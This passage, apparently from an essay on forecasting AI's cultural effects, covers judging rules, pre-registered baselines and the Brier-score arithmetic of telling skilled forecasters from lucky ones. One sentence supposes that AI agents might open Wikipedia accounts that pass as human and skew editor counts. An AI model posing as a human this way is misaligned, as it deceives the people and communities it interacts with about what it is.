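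What a statistic measures can also change. By 2035, AI agents might open Wikipedia accounts that look human, and the count of new editors could rise while the number of new human editors fell. Each question therefore needs a named judge and a rule for handling unreliable data. The researchers should also publish a baseline at the start, such as the previous ten years' trend continued, so that nobody can later choose one that is easier to beat.

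Three questions couldn't show which forecasters were skilled. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each event a 70 per cent chance, and another always answers 50 per cent. The first can expect an average Brier score of 0.21, and the second will score exactly 0.25. But luck strongly affects the first forecaster's results, because each question scores either 0.09 or 0.49. It would take about 84 unrelated questions for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. Questions about AI and culture would require more, because a single change in how people use chatbots could affect many of the answers.
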